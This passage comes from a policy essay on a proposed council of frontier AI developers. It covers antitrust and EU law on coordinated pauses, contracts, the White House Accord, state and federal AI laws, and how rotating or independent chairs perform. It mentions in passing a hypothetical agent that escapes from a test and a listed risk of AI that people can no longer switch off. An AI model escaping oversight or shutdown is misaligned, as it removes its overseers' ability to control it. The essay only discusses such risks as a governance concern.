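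A joint delay could count as limiting output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement between rivals to stop developing new models and keep them off the market, so a court might condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer.

Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that competition on price would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation.

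Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, help prove that an agreement exists. The Swiss model would add to the evidence, because the council would record its votes, the chair would announce the result, and all seven members would defend it in public. A developer that voted against a delay and then complied could end up in court with the others.

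The first antitrust lawsuit over a slowdown came before any council existed. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown and three rival lab leaders publicly agreed, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's X.ai (now SpaceXAI), according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. The case may well fail, since endorsing an idea on social media is not obviously an agreement to do anything. If a council voted four to three for a three-month delay, the minutes would make such a case much easier to win.

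Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss. Suppose a court finds that a three-month delay cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each. They lost $150 million, so the developers owe $450 million. The court can make any one developer pay the whole amount, and that developer cannot claim a share from the others. The smallest member could therefore have to pay all $450 million, even if it had opposed the delay.

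### What European law adds

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements between companies and "decisions by associations of undertakings", which would include a council vote. It mentions limits on technical development. An agreement that breaches it is void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A short delay for a specific test might meet these conditions, but an open-ended slowdown probably would not.

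A case about diesel cars shows why the Commission might be suspicious. German carmakers met for years to discuss technical questions, including the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. If AI developers agreed that 30 days of testing was enough, they could be agreeing not to do more. The council's rules should therefore be minimums that any member may exceed.

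### Standards and shared warnings

Common standards are legally safer than delays, but competitors can abuse them too. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that an American fire safety association would approve plastic pipes in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable, even though they had followed the association's rules. If a majority of the council wrote a test that its rivals' models were bound to fail, it could face a similar claim.

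The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) of 1993 gives some protection to joint research, testing and standard-setting. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts must judge these activities under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government beforehand can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss, which would be $150 million instead of $450 million in the example above. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. Felstead thinks it may therefore not cover pauses, and suggests adding a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

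The council might not qualify as a standards body. The Act requires such a body to offer an appeals process and to balance the interests involved, but only developers would have votes on the council. SAFA might qualify more easily if it gave outsiders real votes. Even then, the protection covers the body but not the companies that take part.

Companies can usually share technical information lawfully if it does not help them coordinate their business plans. Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of information competitors should not share. Suppose X.ai reports that it will miss its June launch because an agent escaped from a test. The permanent office should pass on how the agent escaped but not mention the launch.

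Uncertainty about antitrust law already makes companies cautious. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation by foreign companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. All the members would benefit if competitors couldn't copy their models, so fear of the law is a plausible explanation. It is less convincing when a company gives it as the reason for not delaying its own product.

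Felstead compares the legal risk of several ways of pausing, and similar reasoning gives a rough ranking of the council's other decisions by the same risk. No court has ruled on a council like this one, so the ratings are estimates.

| Council decision | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share emergency contacts or testing methods | Low | Members reveal little about their business plans. |
| Set qualifications for outside auditors | Low, if the process is fair and open | Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason. |
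| Circulate incident reports | Low to moderate | A report may reveal a rival's launch date. |
| Ask one developer to consider a pause | Moderate | The developer decides alone, but a plaintiff may suspect a hidden agreement. |
| Pause whenever an independent auditor finds that any member's model has failed a fixed test | Moderate to high | Rivals do not choose the moment, but one member's failure still stops the others. |
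| Order one developer to delay its model | High | Competitors limit a rival's output. |
| Order all seven to delay | Very high | A court may treat this as illegal per se. |
| Carry out a delay that a statute requires | Very low | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy. |

The decisions that most need to be binding are therefore the riskiest.

### Could the authorities give permission?

In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued joint guidelines on when competitors could work together. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement and, as the American Action Forum recounts, advised businesses to review the statutes and case law themselves. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected decades of court decisions and relied on outdated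 methods.

The old guidelines would not have helped the council much. ICLE, a research centre that wants them restored, says they presumed a collaboration lawful if the companies together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. The EU has a similar limit of 25 per cent for joint research. Seven leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed both limits.

In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security, and the Mercatus Center wanted courts to judge safety testing and standards under the rule of reason. The agencies had issued no such guidance by August, according to Just Security. Even if they issue it, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

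The council could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket recommends these letters as a way to keep a coalition of AI companies from being used to hide a cartel. Just Security objects that a reply often takes months. That is too slow for an emergency, but the council could submit its rules before it started work.

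In September, Amodei went further and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, although Altman said that companies need not wait for an exemption to start work. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said that new rules would protect today's leaders from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

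Most antitrust experts on the panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One doubted, because of the engineers' case, that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. Miller, however, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, since most safety work doesn't involve pausing development.

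The most helpful proposal for the council is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in July. Just Security's article, written by people who helped shape the bill, describes it in detail. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off and AI that helps with biological weapons. Companies could share information about these risks and coordinate delays, provided they notified the Department of Justice before delaying anything. They would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk, and the department could ask a court to stop them.

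It could be difficult to prove that a delay was only for safety. If Google voted to delay an OpenAI model for a biology test and released its own model the same week, OpenAI's customers would doubt that safety was Google's only purpose. The council could strengthen its case by using the same test for everyone and recording its reasons. The bill would only make such a delay lawful, so OpenAI could still ignore the vote unless it had promised to comply.

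### What could a contract do?

Each member could sign a contract to obey the council's votes and to pay a fixed sum if it does not. American courts will normally enforce the payment if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment out of proportion to that harm.

This limits how much a contract can deter. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a developer gains 6 by ignoring a joint delay, and the other six lose 4 each, or 24 in total. A court would probably accept a payment of up to about 24, which is enough to deter cheating if the council detects at least a quarter of violations. If it detects only a tenth, the payment has to be 60, two and a half times the harm, and a court might refuse to enforce it. Better inspections would therefore make the contract easier to enforce, because a smaller payment would be enough to deter cheating.

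Members could pay a deposit when they join, so the council wouldn't have to try to collect money from a company later. They could also agree to give a year's notice before leaving. A developer that gave notice after losing a vote in March would have to comply until the following March, by which time most delays would be over.

No reasonable payment for breaching the contract would deter a company that expected a decisive lead. If it valued the lead at 156, it would breach the contract and pay 24. A judge could order it not to release the model, but its lawyers would argue that the contract violated competition law. Contracts therefore seem adequate for enforcing audits, incident reports and secrecy, but much weaker for delaying releases.

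### Insurers and customers

The card companies rely on banks to enforce their security standard, and AI developers' customers and insurers could help enforce the council's decisions in a similar way. A hospital group could refuse to buy any model that had not passed the council's tests, and an insurer could charge less to cover one that had.

An insurance discount would rarely pay for a long delay, however. Suppose extra testing lowers the chance of an accident costing $10 billion from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The insurer's expected costs fall by $50 million, so that is about the largest discount it can offer. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the largest discount falls to about $5 million. Neither discount would make up for $200 million in sales lost to a delay, though $5 million might cover an outside audit.

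Customers have more influence, particularly governments that buy for millions of employees. But many customers want the newest model as soon as possible, and a bank that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. Customers are more likely to insist on a certificate than to support a delay.

This route avoids some legal trouble as long as each customer decides alone. If the seven developers jointly asked hospitals not to buy from an eighth company, that company could sue them for organising a boycott.

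### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and X.ai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards.

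Reuters reported in December that the companies had until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, so the White House cannot take a company to court for missing these deadlines, but it can put pressure on it in other ways.

The Accord also approves regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, writes that this approval looks like "a soft antitrust waiver" but could as easily be a threat held in reserve. Earlier that month, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI down. The morning after the signing, Ferguson announced that the FTC had been investigating possible harm to consumers from AI, including at several of the signatories.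 In October, the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The administration would therefore probably tolerate a council's votes on standards but might punish its votes on delays. Subscribers could still sue over either kind of vote, even if the president approved of it. The Accord gives the council no power over its members, but if the Accord's auditors also checked whether each company followed the council's rules, the council would need fewer inspectors of its own.

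Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding. The government's minimum standards could then replace some of the council's. The council might still help bring Amazon and Microsoft under the same rules, because neither signed the Accord, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

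California's law offers an indirect way to make some council decisions binding. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, which must explain how it uses industry-consensus best practices. If Meta promised in its framework to follow the council's testing rules and then skipped a test, the state's attorney general could sue, so the council would not have to enforce the rules itself.

The effect would be modest. Meta could rewrite its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, and New York has the same limit for a first violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Embarrassment would probably deter Meta more than the fine would.

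Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company promised in its framework to obey the council and then didn't, an auditor might notice.

The state laws make the council less necessary for basic reporting, but they do not replace early warnings between developers. A report that reaches a state official within 72 hours may not reach a competitor whose model has the same flaw.

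### What Congress could do

A federal law could settle both the antitrust problem and the temptation to cheat, because the law, rather than an agreement among developers, would require them all to wait. None of the three proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in early December has become law. All three would set up evaluations, create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

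| Proposal | Main difference | What would be left for the council |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards. | It could still write common standards, but they would gain no legal force. |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model. | Its votes on releases would be largely unnecessary. It could still share warnings and propose tests. |
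| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for some unintended harm, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow. | It could still share warnings and fill the gap until the law takes effect. |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, and developers would have released many models by then. The Act's liability rule could make insurers more demanding, because they would expect to pay more claims.

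A statute could instead give the council's own votes legal force, for example by requiring developers to follow its standards once a regulator had approved them. FINRA's authority works roughly like this. The regulator would need the power to change or reject a standard, because otherwise four companies could in effect write the law for their competitors.

In November Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

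Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford assessments and evaluators that a start-up might struggle to pay for. But the leaders would lose most from the waiting period, since their models are much stronger. Congress could also reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting small companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold.

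Under Amodei's plan, a government agency would enforce delays, so a rotating chair would have little power over them and could not change their length to help or hurt a particular developer. The plan would still need a definition of a "much stronger" model. The council could suggest a test, but all seven members would know which of their own models it would cover, so the agency should make the final choice.

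## Would another kind of chair do better?

Amodei wants a government agency to decide on delays, and SAFA's planners want a well-known outsider in the chair. Neither plan rotates the chair among companies. So we should compare the rotating chair with three alternatives: an independent outsider, a public official, and a permanent chief executive who answers to a board. The best evidence on how chairs differ comes from governments, which also have to negotiate with rivals.

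### Who gains when countries take turns

Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist at Stockholm University, compared three kinds of chair: those that rotate among member countries, those that members elect from among themselves, and permanent officials of the organisation. He concluded in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) that rotating chairs have more freedom than the other two kinds and turn more negotiations to their own country's advantage, according to *The Role of EEAS Chairs in Council Negotiations* (Juncos and Pomorska, 2024).

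A chair can do this partly because members tell it things they hide from one another. Suppose the developers are negotiating how long before release they must hand over a model for testing. Meta says it will accept no more than 10 days, but would go up to 30. Anthropic demands 60 days, but would settle for 20. Both would accept any period from 20 to 30 days, yet the talks could fail because neither reveals its real limit. If both tell the chair their limits in confidence, it can propose a period they will accept. It will propose 20 days if it wants little testing and 30 if it wants more.

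In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) expects chairs to make agreements more likely and also to shift those agreements towards their own preferences. How far chairs can do this depends on how the members choose and control them.

| Kind of chair | How members keep control | Who is likely to gain | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members | Each turn ends soon | Whoever is chairing, so the gains are shared over time | Lack of continuity |
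| Elected from the members | They choose someone with moderate or weak views, limit the term or appoint co-chairs | No single member, if the controls work | Controlling the chair takes effort |
| Permanent official | They supervise the official | The organisation's own goals, and often the most ambitious members | The official may have different aims from the members |

In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg tested the theory on six negotiations that Germany, Finland, France, Sweden and Denmark chaired between 1999 and 2002. He used documents and interviews to reconstruct each one, and asked whether the result would have been the same with another country in the chair. He then reviewed talks on European security, world trade, the law of the sea, the ozone layer and climate change, where members choose their chairs in other ways.

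In one of the EU cases, environment ministers were close to agreeing in early 1999 on a law that would make carmakers pay for recycling old cars. German carmakers objected to the cost, and Germany, which held the chair, postponed the decision. The same could easily happen on a council of AI developers, where the company in the chair would not need to lobby a government first.

In 2000, France chaired the talks on reforming the EU's treaties. Tallberg argues that a chair can rescue such talks from deadlock and influence who benefits. The governments reached a deal, and France kept as many votes as Germany, which had over 20 million more people.

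These cases show that a chair can have this influence, but not how often it does. Tallberg chose chairs with strong views because their influence is easier to trace, and relied mainly on other people's accounts for the bodies outside the EU. The bodies also differ in their voting rules, which makes it hard to isolate the chair's effect. Tallberg expects a chair to have more influence under majority voting than under unanimity, so a council without vetoes should be especially careful about what it lets its chair do.

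### The EU's switch to permanent chairs

For decades, the country that held the EU's rotating presidency also chaired the EU's foreign policy committees. Critics complained that each country set the agenda to suit itself and that policy lacked continuity. After the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, officials of the EU's new diplomatic service, the EEAS, began chairing many of these committees. Juncos and Pomorska call this change the closest thing to a social experiment. They conducted 40 interviews with national diplomats and the new chairs between 2017 and 2019.

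Many of the diplomats did not trust the permanent chairs. They thought the EEAS had its own agenda, complained that papers arrived late, and suspected it of withholding information to influence the outcome. One interviewee said that countries had been "more lenient towards the rotating presidency" because they would hold it themselves one day. Most of the permanent chairs were on loan from national governments and expected to return, so some colleagues also suspected them of favouring their own countries.

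Juncos and Pomorska agree with Tallberg that permanent officials have less influence than rotating chairs. Tallberg emphasises the formal limits that members put on a chair, but Juncos and Pomorska think the new chairs were weak mainly because the diplomats saw them as biased outsiders. If Tallberg is right, developers could make an outside chair effective by giving it more powers. On Juncos and Pomorska's account, the developers would have to trust the outsider first.

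The interviews measure how diplomats felt, not how many agreements they reached. Diplomats who had lost their turn as chair also had a reason to remember rotation favorably.

Research on climate talks supports the emphasis on trust. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) found that negotiators let a chair mediate when they believe it is competent and acts in everyone's interest. *The ‘power of process’* compares the 2009 Copenhagen summit, which broke down, with the Cancún summit a year later, which reached agreement. The countries' power and interests had hardly changed, so the study attributes much of the difference to how the host government and the United Nations managed the talks. Denmark and Mexico had received the presidency under the same rotation among world regions, so who holds the chair may matter as much as how members choose the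 chair.

A newer argument for rotation is that it can keep members from leaving the group. UniDistance's *Rotierende Führung und die Stabilität von Koalitionen* describes a game and a laboratory experiment in which three players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different option. When their interests differ widely, full rotation is the most stable arrangement, because under any other, some players could do better by breaking away together. But the game assumes that everyone gains by coordinating. That assumption fits a choice between safety tests better than a promise to delay a profitable model, because each company would be tempted to break that promise.

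### An independent outsider

An independent chair would have no model to sell, so X.ai could report an escaped agent to a retired judge without worrying that the judge would speed up a competing launch. An outsider can also lead rivals who would never accept one another as chair. For example, the former American senator George Mitchell chaired the talks that produced Northern Ireland's peace agreement in 1998.

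SAFA's planners were considering several such people in September 2026. According to 李, the candidates for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the three companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. For scientific adviser, the planners were considering Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. They had not yet approached everyone on the list, and some candidates may no longer have been under consideration.

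The list includes people who served presidents of both parties, which could help SAFA survive a change of government. It also shows how hard it is to find someone who understands AI and has no ties to the industry. Krishnan used to be a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Rice has much more experience with negotiation than with AI, so she would depend on advisers to judge a technical dispute.

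An outsider also needs protection from the companies that pay the salary. The council could require five votes to appoint the chair, offer a single term of five years, and allow dismissal only for misconduct. The chair would then have no reason to please anyone to win another term. But members might have to put up with a poor chair for five years, much longer than they would under rotation.

### A public official

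A public official with legal powers could order OpenAI to delay a model without the antitrust risk its competitors would face if they did so. The official would also answer to elected politicians, who have to think about people other than AI companies and their customers.

Lab leaders disagree about what kind of official they want. According to Axios, Altman, unlike Amodei, preferred a US-led international forum similar to the agency that inspects nuclear programmes. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

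The main objection to having an official as chair is political. An official whom the president could dismiss would have been very unlikely to propose a slowdown in September, when Trump was threatening companies that tried one. A fixed term would help, but courts have sometimes stopped Congress from protecting officials from dismissal. Foreign developers such as Cohere might also wonder whether an American official would treat them the same as American developers.

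Governments would also struggle to match the labs' salaries. An official who relied on the labs for technical advice could come to see the risks much as the labs do.

### What FINRA's board can and cannot do

A permanent chief executive can learn the job over several years and has full-time staff to handle emergencies, even at weekends. The Frontier Model Forum chose this arrangement in 2023, when it appointed Meserole. McKay's *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director* reported that the forum's founders also launched a $10 million fund for independent safety research at the time. Unlike a company holding a rotating chair, Meserole did not have to hand over the work after a year.

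FINRA, which SAFA's planners took as their model, shows how a stronger version works. American brokers generally have to join FINRA before they can deal with the public, and it has more than 3,000 member firms. Those firms elect seven of its governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The other seats go to public governors, who must be in the majority, and to other industry governors. The board appoints a chief executive to run the organisation.

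FINRA's federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has to approve most of FINRA's new rules and can change existing ones. If a broker persuades retired customers to buy unsuitable funds, FINRA's staff can bring a case before a panel, which usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The broker's competitors never vote on the punishment as a group.

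FINRA can impose serious penalties. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for failures that included giving customers misleading information. It was FINRA's largest penalty at the time, equal to about 7 per cent of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

But FINRA and its predecessor have also missed large frauds. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that, between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources had given it credible warnings about Allen Stanford's fraud. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found work at another firm. Critics take this as evidence that an industry regulator is too lenient with its members. But a government agency is not necessarily better. The SEC received six substantive complaints about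 Bernard Madoff, yet did not uncover his fraud, which was much larger than Stanford's, before it collapsed in 2008.

FINRA's power also depends on the SEC, the agency above it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Alpine had argued that a private body may not use government power without supervision.

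SAFA would copy FINRA without the SEC and without compulsory membership. This avoids Alpine's objection, because a company that SAFA expelled could still sell its models. But it also means SAFA could not treat X.ai the way FINRA treated Robinhood, however good SAFA's chief executive was. Stan reported that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI. According to 李's summary, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worries by creating a new organisation, without necessarily solving the problem.

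### How to repair the Swiss design

A developer council could borrow some strengths of these alternatives and still rotate its chair. Five changes seem most useful.

One alternative is to shorten the chair's term from a year to six months, so that the last developer waits three years for its first turn instead of six. The EU has used six-month terms since 1958, so they are workable. But the chair would change hands twice as often, and a company that wanted to delay reporting an accident until a friendlier chair took over would have a shorter wait.

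The second change is to let only a permanent secretariat hold confidential data. Developers would send their incident reports and test results to the secretariat, which would tell members only what they needed to vote. The chair would then no longer be able to learn that a rival's launch was in trouble. If the secretariat employed 40 specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $20 million a year, almost seven times the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue in 2025.

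Members would also have to vote on summaries they could not check, and might come to suspect the secretariat the way EU diplomats suspected the EEAS. The council could let any two members ask an outside auditor to compare a summary with the original report. It should also hire its own staff instead of borrowing them from the labs, because someone who expects to return to Google will find it hard to be neutral about it.

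The third change is to give the casting vote to an independent member, who would vote only in a tie, so that no competitor could break a tie over a developer's accident. The chair would then lose its advantage in voting power when one developer is absent. The six remaining developers and the independent would each score 0.3125 on the Banzhaf index, the same as a developer in the full council, because the independent would in effect take the absent company's place.

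The independent member would make both justified and mistaken pauses easier to extend. In the earlier emergency example, an independent who judged the danger as accurately as the other members could supply the fourth vote in a tie. The council would then extend 93 per cent of justified pauses instead of 84 per cent, but also 26 per cent of false alarms instead of 16 per cent. If the six developers split into two lasting camps of three, the independent would decide every case, so both camps would have good reason to lobby that person.

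The fourth change is an automatic succession that no vote can block. The next company would take over at midnight on the last day of the term, so members could not leave the chair empty as Serbia and its allies did in Yugoslavia. The drawback is that a company would still take its turn after a serious accident of its own, though the vice-chair would handle that case. A company could lose its turn only by losing its seat, and the independent member, rather than its rivals, should decide whether it still met the written membership criteria.

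The last change would require at least four of the seven members to approve any public statement the chair made in the council's name. This would prevent a chair from making promises as Merz did in Tripoli, or from using a speech to advertise its own approach to safety. Requiring all seven to agree would give each member a veto again.

The record of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization offers some support for having the council approve its statements jointly. Over 25 years, the judges' rulings showed no systematic bias towards their own countries, except for one linked to the nationality of the judge who was chairing. Governments may find it easier to put pressure on someone they can single out. But joint approval takes time, so the council would need to agree on the wording of emergency alerts in advance. Joint approval would also add to the antitrust risk.

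Together, these changes would make the chair much less useful as a mediator. If Meta and Anthropic no longer confided in the chair, it could not discover that both would accept 20 to 30 days of testing. The independent member could take over mediating. The chairing company would then mainly prepare the agenda and run the meetings, and might send someone junior to do it.

The table compares the five designs. Its ratings are judgements, and a good chair could do better than they suggest. An independent or official chair might lead the same seven voting developers, while the chief executive answers to a board with a majority of public members, like FINRA's.

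| Design | Neutrality | Speed | Expertise | Access to secrets | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Swiss design | Low at any moment, since a competitor is always chairing | High for alerts, because the chair can act alone | High | The chair sees rivals' incident reports | Fair against one company, poor against the industry |
| Amended Swiss design | Medium, as an outsider breaks ties | High for alerts, lower for public statements | High | Only the secretariat sees full reports | Better against one company, still poor against the industry |
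| Independent chair | High, if the chair has no ties to a developer | Medium, as the chair may need advice first | Depends on the person | Can be wide, since the chair has nothing to sell | Depends on who appoints and pays the chair |
| Public official | High between companies, but open to political pressure | High with legal powers, low without them | Medium, because labs pay more | Wide if the law requires disclosure | Fair, but companies can lobby the government |
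| Chief executive under a board | Fairly high, if public members have a majority | High, with full-time staff | High, and it grows over time | Wide, under strict confidentiality rules | Fairly good under a strong regulator, weaker without one |
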